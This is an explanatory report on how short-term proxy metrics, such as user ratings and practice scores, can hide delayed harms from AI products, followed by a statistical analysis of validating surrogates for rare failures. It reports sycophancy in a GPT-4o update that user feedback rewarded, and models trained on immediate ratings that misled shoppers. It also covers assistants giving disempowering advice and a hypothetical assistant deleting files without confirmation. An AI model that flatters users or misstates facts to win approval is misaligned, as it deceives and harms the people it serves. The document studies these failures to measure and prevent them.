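In April 2025 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that it had trained and tested partly with users' ratings. The update tested well, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users. This is the best-known case of a misleading short-term measurement in an AI product, although OpenAI published no long-term outcomes for it. Stronger evidence comes from randomised experiments on personal advice and schoolwork. Studies of doctors and programmers are more mixed.

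### A ChatGPT update that did well in its A/B test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, passed its checks. OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, checked it for safety, had experts talk to it, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

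The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was too sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

Training was part of the cause. A reward signal determines which answers training makes more likely, and OpenAI had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had trained the model to earn approval, then treated approval as evidence that the model was good.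 No test in the launch process measured sycophancy directly.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

Later press reporting suggests that the internal warning was more specific than OpenAI's account implied. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations. Three employees said the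 team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

Both proxies, ratings and daily return, improved in a randomised test. The evidence that users were worse off is weaker, since it comes from public complaints and OpenAI's own judgement rather than a later comparison of the two arms. The proxies therefore failed to reveal a serious fault, but the case is not a measured reversal. A longer test might not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery may keep rating it highly. The fault was obvious within two days of the full launch, once many more people were using the model and complaining in public.

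According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback restored a version from late March that was itself sycophantic. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Without a comparison group, the reports can't show how many crises any version caused.

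There was already some reason to doubt daily return as a surrogate. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A surrogate should at least correlate with better outcomes, and heavy use did not. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT nevertheless told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

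### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how AI flattery affects people in two randomised experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that sided with either the narrator or the commenters, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had made either flattering or not.

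| Flattering AI compared with non-flattering AI | Hypothetical conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between these two models on ratings, trust or intended use would pick the one that left people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour.

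The researchers checked that the flattering model was realistic, in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. In a separate test, they gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

The two measurements moved in opposite directions, but there was no delay between them. Participants stated their intentions right after reading or chatting, and the experiments did not measure whether they later apologised or whether the relationship suffered. Willingness to repair a conflict is therefore also a proxy, though plausibly closer to the outcome than a rating is. In the experiment on real conflicts, some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. A company could still use the result by asking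 similar questions in a two-week test and adding the answers to its surrogates.

### How users rate advice once they have acted on it

A study of real conversations suggests that later ratings would correct some of these errors and miss others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call disempowerment, in which an assistant leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant they studied, Claude. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, whether or not it did so.

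To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share rated thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |

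In a typical case of acting against one's values, someone sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant had written, and soon regretted it. The ratings show only correlations, so they do not establish a surrogate paradox. The first two rows are consistent with people enjoying advice when they get it and disliking it once they have followed it, but the study compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time. The classifier also identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group are almost guaranteed. It is also unknown how the same users would have rated different advice.

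The result for false beliefs is most relevant to OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction. Users who regret sending a message can report it a week later, but someone an assistant has convinced of a conspiracy theory may be just as satisfied after a year, so asking for a rating later would not reveal the harm.

High ratings for such conversations do not necessarily make the next model worse. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the preference model neither reproduced the bias in the raw ratings nor discouraged disempowering answers.

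### Training on feedback given in hindsight

When consequences become clear quickly, a company can ask for the rating afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this as a way of training models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and people generally judge an answer as soon as they have read it. To rate advice at that point, they have to predict how well it will turn out. If U is how well things actually go for the user, the two kinds of rating reflect different averages of U:

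immediate rating: the average of U given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight rating: the average of U given what happens when the user acts

A model can raise the immediate rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. Optimism alone doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because by then the user has seen the result.

In the main experiment, a shopping assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. True utility was −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1. A larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

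Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, although neither did. The researchers then trained a model on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and both satisfaction and true utility rose. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

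The researchers then compared two trained models with 200 human participants, half of whom used each model.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The simulated training is a true reversal, because satisfaction rose while the outcome got worse. Among the human participants, the immediate ratings did not differ clearly between the models. The difference was 0.05, about a third of its standard error, yet one model left people much worse off than the other. An A/B test based on these ratings would have given no reason to prefer either model.

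Hindsight training also changed behaviour outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

The delay in these experiments was only minutes, and the purchases were imaginary. A simulator can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution. To simulate how much skill a programmer will have lost after a year of using an assistant, a company would need to know how early use affects later skill, and if it already knew that, it would have little need for a surrogate.

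### Practice with AI and exams without it

Schools can measure skill directly by taking the assistant away. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of mathematics practice that did this. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school, over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. All then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports the results.

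| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version | +127% | About the same |

The ordinary chatbot produced a true reversal. The proxy was the number of practice problems solved, and the outcome was the score on the later test. Random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot caused the changes in both. Solving more practice problems is normally a good sign because it usually means that a student has understood the topic. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the chatbot as a crutch, having it solve problems they would have learned from solving themselves. Of the three routes to reversal, this is a harmful direct effect.

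A company could not have detected the harm from the size of the gain in practice scores, because the tutor version raised those scores by far more than the ordinary chatbot and did no measurable harm. The company would have needed to know how students were getting their answers. Asking students how much they had learned would not have been enough, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI overestimated this.

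The trial measured what students had learned from a few lessons, so it does not show a lasting loss of ability. Other experiments have found benefits. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without access to AI. Those with access scored higher on a test taken without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later, so the overall effect weakened but did not reverse. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This difference is less certain than the average effect because the experiment varied access to AI, not how students used it.

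In a UK classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a supervised AI tutor helped students correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did. The trial again measured an immediate outcome. The researchers say that measuring longer-term effects would require a different design, in which students receive one kind of support throughout and are followed for months.

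The evidence covering several years is observational. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give it. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 26.9 percent in college and 31.3 percent in high school, but did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also report that students built less durable knowledge.

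Faster completion would look like an improvement on most dashboards, but the study supports the idea that a slow loss of learning can accompany it. Because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, the estimates depend on the assumption that the two types of problem would otherwise have followed similar trends. The cause is therefore less certain than it would be with a randomised trial.

### Doctors who work with AI and then without it

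AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths with this help. The delayed harm would be that doctors become worse at finding growths when the software is off.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that found signs of such a loss at four centres in Poland. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and included only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

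The study was observational, so its evidence is a correlation consistent with lost skill. The patients whom doctors examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, and detection may have changed with the season or for other reasons. A fall in unassisted detection also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because assisted procedures may have found more. The fall matters most if the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

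A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
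|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Detection did not differ significantly between the first and last phases in either group. The inexperienced doctors improved while the software was on, but no clear gain remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence against lost skill than it first appears. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall in detection from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also had no random assignment, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The Norwegian and Polish studies measured detection differently, so they may not conflict.

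Learning with AI may even help some beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with the software performed better when working independently. With so few doctors, differences in individual ability could easily explain the result.

### Twice as much code, with fewer people reading it

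Software has the largest body of evidence in which output rose and the available measures of quality did not get worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI.

| | Before | End of study |
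|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI may not have caused all of the increase. The researchers compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

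The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, when it should have risen if AI were adding a lot of faulty code to the product. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Harm could still appear later, because these quality measures are themselves proxies. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. Reverts per developer still rose by a factor of 1.4, but total output rose faster. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The extra fixes might have repaired old faults or new ones that AI introduced. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no records linking each fix to its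 cause.

For delayed harm, the outcomes that matter are how often the software fails and how hard it is to change a year or more later. The study measured neither, and findings from other research conflict. He and colleagues cite an earlier study of open-source projects in which a coding assistant increased short-term speed and long-term complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI than other code. So far, the company has seen a large gain in the proxy and detected no reversal, but it couldn't have detected one without measuring long-term outcomes.

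### Harms common enough to measure

The best-supported reversals came from measuring people while the AI was helping or pleasing them. The practice scores included the chatbot's contribution, and the shoppers gave their first rating before they knew what they had bought. A test without the chatbot and a check of the product revealed the harm quickly, so a company could have found either problem within a two-week test by adding the corresponding measurement.

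These studies provide little evidence of how often reversals happen in AI products, because researchers chose to study flattery, learning and loss of skill where they already suspected a conflict between short-term and long-term effects. The effects of ordinary changes to an assistant may reverse as rarely as workshop participants believe the effects of changes to online platforms do. No published study has followed hundreds of AI product tests as Netflix's researchers followed theirs.

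None of these studies estimates how a change affects the risk of a rare catastrophic failure. Their outcomes were common enough to compare in modest samples. Every student has a test score, and the Polish doctors found adenomas in about a quarter of procedures. If an assistant causes 20 irreversible data losses per million users a year, a trial with 1,000 users would have one loss every 50 years on average. The deaths that journalists linked to ChatGPT are catastrophic, but there was no comparison group from which to estimate an effect.

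Sharma and colleagues found rare harms, including signs in about one conversation in 5,600 that a user had acted against their own values. They could detect these harms because users described what they had done and how they felt about it in the same conversation. Users can't report a harm they don't yet know about, such as an assistant deleting a folder.

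## Why rare, late failures resist statistical validation

Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, writes that the main reason to want a surrogate is that the outcome of interest is rare, distant or both. In the example of the assistant that stops asking, the irreversible data losses are both rare and distant. Surrogates are also hardest to check for outcomes of this kind.

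A large platform can learn from its logs which users are likely to lose files. Doing so takes much less data than showing that a surrogate predicts how a new feature will change the number of losses.

### Predicting who will lose files

At 10 losses per million users a year, a platform with 100 million users has about 1,000 a year. The company could train a model on these to estimate each user's risk from signs such as how many files the assistant deletes and whether the user keeps backups. Tan and Heagerty (2019) point out in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* that the number of recorded cases often limits the accuracy of such models, however many people the data cover.

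The company also has to find the cases. Its logs show deletions, but a person may have to investigate each one to learn whether it was a mistake and whether a copy survives. Tan and Heagerty faced a similar problem with spinal fractures, which clinicians had to confirm from radiology reports. They propose reviewing more of the records that contain an easily detected warning sign, such as a keyword. In their example, 10 percent of patients have the condition, and the sign appears in 40 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who don't. If reviewers read 500 records, half of them with the sign, they find 134 cases on average. They would have to read 1,340 randomly chosen records to find as many.

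For much rarer outcomes, the number of false alarms matters most. If one user in 100,000 loses data, and a warning sign appears in 40 percent of those users and 5 percent of others, a reviewer would find one loss per 12,500 flagged users. If the sign appeared in only 0.1 percent of other users, the reviewer would find one per 250. In both cases, the reviewer would miss the 60 percent of losses that don't show the sign.

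The company could use a model trained this way to offer backups to the users most at risk, for example, but not to determine whether a new feature is safe.

### Why predicting losses is not enough

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses a simple graph to show that a surrogate can predict the outcome perfectly within each arm and still give the wrong sign for the treatment's effect. The same could happen with data loss. Suppose that in each arm, a user's risk of data loss is exactly proportional to the number of files the assistant deletes. The feature halves deletions, perhaps because it archives old files instead. But users no longer check each deletion, so each one carries four times the risk, and the feature doubles the overall risk of data loss even though it reduces deletions.

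| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Files deleted per user per week | 10 | 5 |
| Yearly losses per million users, for each weekly deletion | 1 | 4 |
| Yearly losses per million users | 10 | 20 |

Based on the historical link, the company would predict that losses will fall from 10 to 5 per million. They rise to 20.

The paper's real example is hormone replacement therapy. Cholesterol had been a good surrogate for cardiovascular events with statins, which lower both. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events.

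People's reactions to the surrogate can also distort its link to the outcome. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important reason why a surrogate that predicts patients' outcomes may not predict treatment effects. Doctors who see a poor early response often choose a more aggressive treatment, which may then improve survival. Similarly, a user who catches a mistake by the assistant in the first week may start keeping backups. Users who caught early mistakes would then have fewer losses in the logs, but a feature that causes more mistakes would not be safer.

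The company therefore needs trial-level validation across many experiments to learn whether a surrogate predicts effects. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, puts the minimum at about 10 trials. Its researchers had only two, so they grouped the hospitals by region and treated the 28 groups as separate trials. A company could similarly split one very large experiment by country. The split would show how one feature's effects vary by country, but not how effects vary between features, which is what the company needs to know.

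### The ceiling on R-squared

Each experiment also has to measure the effect on losses precisely. Suppose the company follows a million users per arm for a year, and the true rate of loss is about 10 per million in both arms. The number of losses in each arm has a variance of about 10 from chance alone, so the difference between the arms has a variance of about 20 and a standard error of about 4.5 per million.

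Even for the feature that doubles the loss rate, a year-long test would have slightly less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant increase. The feature adds 10 losses per million, and the standard error in that experiment is about 5.5.

Most features probably change the rate by much less. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 per million, the variance of the true effects is 4, and

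highest possible R² = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + sampling variance) = 4 / (4 + 20) ≈ 0.17

Even a surrogate that perfectly predicted every feature's true effect would explain only 17 percent of the variation in measured effects, because the rest is noise. An analyst who did not account for this limit would reject a perfect surrogate. The limit is higher when experiments are larger and when features differ more in their true effects on losses.

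| Users per arm, followed for a year | Ceiling if true effects vary by 2 per million | Ceiling if true effects vary by 5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 5 million | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 20 million | 0.80 | 0.96 |

To raise the ceiling from 0.17 to 0.8, the company would need about 20 million users per arm in every experiment. If no user took part in more than one experiment at a time, a platform with 100 million users could run two of these a year, so ten would take five years. Shorter tests have a much lower ceiling, below 0.01 for a 14-day test with a million users per arm.

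Low ceilings occur even for common outcomes. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) calls this ratio the outcome's reliability and reports it for 262 experiments on a consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers per arm. The outcome was profit during the test and the four weeks after it, which the platform can calculate for every customer. Its reliability was 0.104, compared with a median of 0.759 for the 69 candidate surrogates. Because a few experiments dominated the fitted lines, the 262 experiments provided only about as much information as ten equally informative ones for a typical surrogate.

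Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't reduce the noise within each one, which limits how high the estimated R² tends to be. In the simulations in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, the true R² was 0.90. With 60 patients per trial, the median estimate was 0.93 for 5 trials but 0.78 for 30. A line can fit five points well by chance, and the extra trials mainly removed the resulting overestimate. With 300 patients in each of the 30 trials, the estimate rose to 0.87.

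*Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) likewise found that estimates of trial-level association are more accurate when censoring is low, meaning that few patients leave the study or reach its end before the outcome occurs. In the data-loss example, about 99.999 percent of users are censored because they reach the end of the year without a loss.

### Subtracting the noise

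Since the company knows roughly how much noise to expect, it could correct the observed R² by dividing it by the ceiling. But the ceiling also depends on how much the true effects vary, which the company has to estimate from the same noisy experiments.

If a company has 100 year-long experiments with a million users per arm, its estimate of the variance of the true effects on losses would average about 4, with a standard error of about 3.4. A typical 95 percent interval would run from −3 to 11, so the company could not rule out that all its features have the same effect on losses. About one time in eight, the estimate would be negative, making the corrected R² meaningless.

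Provenzano had this problem with profit. The interval for profit's reliability ran from −0.27 to 0.32, and one standard correction produced a correlation that was undefined or outside the possible range in 42.5 percent of resampled datasets.

Correcting for noise can also lead a company to choose a worse surrogate. In simulations based on the same archive, uncorrected correlations ranked a pair of surrogates correctly 82 percent of the time. Methods that removed all the noise shared by the surrogate and the outcome did so at most 74 percent of the time. The shared noise reflects how strongly the surrogate and profit are correlated among customers. In this archive, surrogates with a stronger correlation also tended to track effects on profit better. Correcting for the shared noise removed that information but left the noise in the profit estimates.

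This does not justify trusting uncorrected correlations when the outcome is data loss. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulated data itself, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell from 82 to 60 percent. The method had worked because the correlation across customers happened to be informative about effects. In the deleted-files example, the correlation across users was perfect but predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

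### When every loss could belong to one arm

If the company cannot validate the surrogate, it can still ask how wrong the index might be. Athey and colleagues derive limits on this error for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user loses a file. These limits require comparability but not surrogacy.

Suppose a group of users have the same surrogates and earlier characteristics, and half of them are in each arm. Let μ be their risk according to the historical data. Under comparability, their average risk across the two arms must equal μ. The feature does the most harm if users in the control arm have no risk and those in the treatment arm have a risk of 2μ. It does the most good if the reverse is true. The direct effect therefore lies between −2μ and +2μ.

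When the surrogates barely differ between the arms, the true effect can differ from the index's estimate by up to about twice the base rate, in either direction. If the base rate is 10 losses per million and the index predicts one fewer, the true effect could still be anywhere from about 20 fewer to 20 more per million. For 100 million users, the feature could prevent or cause up to about 2,000 losses a year.

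From the historical data, the company expects about 20 losses a year among its two million test users, but it cannot tell from those data which arm the losses will fall in. They could all fall in the treatment arm or all in the control arm. Surrogates that separated the arms better would not narrow this range of possible splits unless they revealed almost with certainty which arm each user was in.

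A range of 40 per million is too wide to determine the sign of the effect, although it looks narrow because the outcome is rare. The company can't narrow it without either assuming surrogacy or placing some other limit on the direct effect.

### Failures with no history

The limit of 20 losses per million on the possible harm depends on comparability, the assumption that users in the test lose files at the same average rate as earlier users with the same surrogates. This assumption is least plausible when a feature can do something that no earlier version could.

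Suppose earlier versions of the assistant had no access to users' backups and the new one does. No past user lost a backup to the assistant, so a model trained on their data will predict zero risk for everyone. Doubling that prediction still gives zero, so the limits would put the feature's effect on lost backups at exactly zero, the narrowest possible range, even though this is where the company has the least evidence.

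A more realistic assumption would be that only the control arm resembles the historical data, but then those data put no limit on the loss rate in the treatment arm.

Athey and colleagues also derive a range for when comparability fails but surrogacy holds, and its width does not depend on the base rate. Suppose that, given their surrogates, half of the users have a 51 percent probability of being in the treatment arm and the other half have a 49 percent probability. The range is then 4 percentage points wide, or 40,000 losses per million, a thousand times wider than the range under comparability.

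If users noticed every loss immediately, a 14-day test with a million users in the treatment arm and no losses would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, rates above about 78 per million users a year. The test would not limit the possible rate of losses that come to light only after it ends.

The test may also leave out people who are at risk. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments include too many highly active users and can miss people who don't use the product during the test. Someone who asks the assistant twice a year to tidy a drive will probably not appear in a two-week test, and may be slow to notice a missing folder.

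### Losses that nobody records

The calculations above assume that the company eventually learns of every loss, but the historical data include only losses that someone discovered, attributed to the assistant and reported. A person who can't find a file may assume that they deleted it themselves. In the data, this person looks the same as someone who lost nothing, so the index is fitted as if such losses did not occur.

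If people discovered half of all losses regardless of who they were and how they used the assistant, the effects the index predicts would be half as large, but their direction could still be right. The share they discover probably varies, however, because people who often open their own files are more likely to notice that one is missing.

| | True yearly losses per million | Share discovered and reported | Yearly losses per million in the data |
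|---|---|---|---|
| Users who often open their files | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Users who rarely open their files | 20 | 20% | 4 |

In these invented figures, people who rarely open their files have twice the true risk but less than half the recorded risk. If a new feature did so much of the work that people stopped opening their files, the index would predict fewer losses even though losses would increase.

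Even a long experiment that measures losses directly can have this bias. A confirmation prompt tells the user what the assistant is about to delete, so removing the prompts may make losses both more common and harder to notice. Suppose users discover half of the 10 losses per million without the feature, but only a fifth of the 20 losses with it. The company would record 5 losses per million without the feature and 4 with it.

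Statistical methods for missing outcomes do not solve the problem. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* recommends correcting the index's predictions with the outcomes already available. This correction requires those outcomes to be a random sample, but the losses a company knows about are the ones that were easiest to notice. The company also can't tell which outcomes are missing, because an undiscovered loss looks the same as no loss.

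A company could audit the files of a random sample of users, but at 10 losses per million it would have to audit 100,000 users to find one loss on average. The correction is also less reliable when there are few events. In a sample of 30,000 people from an advertising dataset where conversions were rare, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 85 percent of the time.

The same paper tested a diagnostic that compares the index with the corrected estimate and flags a problem if they disagree. In data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by about 25 percent and its intervals contained the true effect only 7 percent of the time. The diagnostic flagged a problem in only 11 percent of random splits of the data, so a company should not treat passing it as validation.

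### What pooling and modelling assume

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that a company with enough experiments can recover how true effects on the surrogate and the outcome vary together, even if each experiment is too noisy to be informative on its own. One of their methods pairs each user's results with the effect estimated from everyone else in the same experiment. This removes shared noise, much as splitting experiments does, and the remaining noise averages out as experiments accumulate.

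Statistical validation could work for data losses on a very large platform. Suppose a surrogate predicts effects on losses perfectly and the company measures effects on the surrogate precisely. With 100 experiments, each lasting a year with a million users per arm, the company could estimate the slope relating the two effects with a standard error of about 22 percent of the slope. That would be good evidence that features which improve the surrogate tend to reduce losses.

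To judge a particular feature, however, the company also needs to know its direct effect. Bibaut and colleagues allow for direct effects but assume these are unrelated to the effects on the surrogate. Even if that assumption holds, their method predicts only the part of a feature's effect that passes through the surrogate. Removing confirmation prompts would probably violate the assumption, because it lets the assistant finish more tasks and also lets more mistakes through.

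The company would also learn little from the 100 experiments about how large direct effects usually are. If these effects had a standard deviation of 2 per million, as large as the effects that pass through the surrogate, the company would probably fail to detect them.

Hierarchical models add the assumption, shared by Elliott's method, that the true effects in every experiment come from one common distribution. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) estimates this distribution from 307 tests of a recommendation system. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is strong but found no significant evidence against it in its data. The assumption lets the company use what it knows about old features in place of evidence about the new one.

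That substitution can hide a warning of a rare harm. Suppose a year-long test with a million users per arm finds 20 losses with the feature and 10 without. If past effects followed a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 per million, the model would reduce the estimated increase from 10 per million to about 1.2. This is reasonable if the feature resembles earlier ones, since a difference that large would then usually be due to chance. But if the feature can fail in a new way, the reduction obscures the first sign of harm.

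*A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) relaxes the assumption by letting the link between surrogate and outcome differ between classes of treatment. A similar shortage of events motivated the method, because some newer cancer drugs are so effective that trials record few deaths and measure the effect on survival poorly. A company could treat changes to the assistant's permissions as one class and changes to its interface as another, then use results from both to improve the estimates for each. But it would have to assume that a class with no earlier experiments resembles the others.

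The remaining option is to count a milder, more frequent event, such as a mistaken deletion that the user reverses in time. The company then has many more events to compare, but it has to assume that a feature that changes the rate of reversible mistakes also changes the rate of irreversible losses by a similar proportion.

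## Warning events as surrogates for rare failures

A warning event is a milder, more frequent event on the causal path to a rare failure. For the assistant that stops asking, mistaken deletions could serve as one. Suppose that without the feature, 10,000 mistaken deletions happen per million users a year and one in 1,000 becomes an irreversible loss, which gives the 10 losses assumed earlier. Suppose also that the feature doubles the number of mistaken deletions but doesn't change the one-in-1,000 chance. A 14-day test with a million users per arm would then record about 384 mistaken deletions in the control arm and 767 in the treatment arm, a difference 11 times its standard error. The same test would record, on average, about 0.4 irreversible losses in the control arm and 0.8 in the treatment arm.

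Few companies could test statistically whether the one-in-1,000 chance is the same in both arms, so most would have to defend that assumption with knowledge of how the failure happens. Drug regulators and road-safety researchers have relied on such knowledge for decades.

### Liver tests and liver failure

Some drugs cause liver failure in a few of the people who take them. According to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), most drugs that regulators withdrew for this reason had caused death or a liver transplant in no more than one in 10,000 patients. Companies typically test a new drug on 1,000 to 3,000 people before approval, so they rarely see even one case.

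Blood tests can show signs of liver injury. Injured liver cells leak enzymes called aminotransferases, but a high enzyme level is a poor warning by itself. The drug tacrine raises it in up to half of patients without causing liver failure. Another test measures bilirubin, a pigment the liver clears from the blood. A healthy liver has so much spare capacity to do this that bilirubin builds up only after extensive damage.

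Hy's law, named after the physician Hyman Zimmerman, combines the two tests. A patient meets it if the enzymes exceed three times the upper limit of normal, bilirubin exceeds twice its limit, and there is no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis or a blocked bile duct. Zimmerman observed that 10 to 50 percent of such patients died. The FDA uses the low end of that range and expects a drug to cause liver failure at least one-tenth as often as it causes Hy's law cases.

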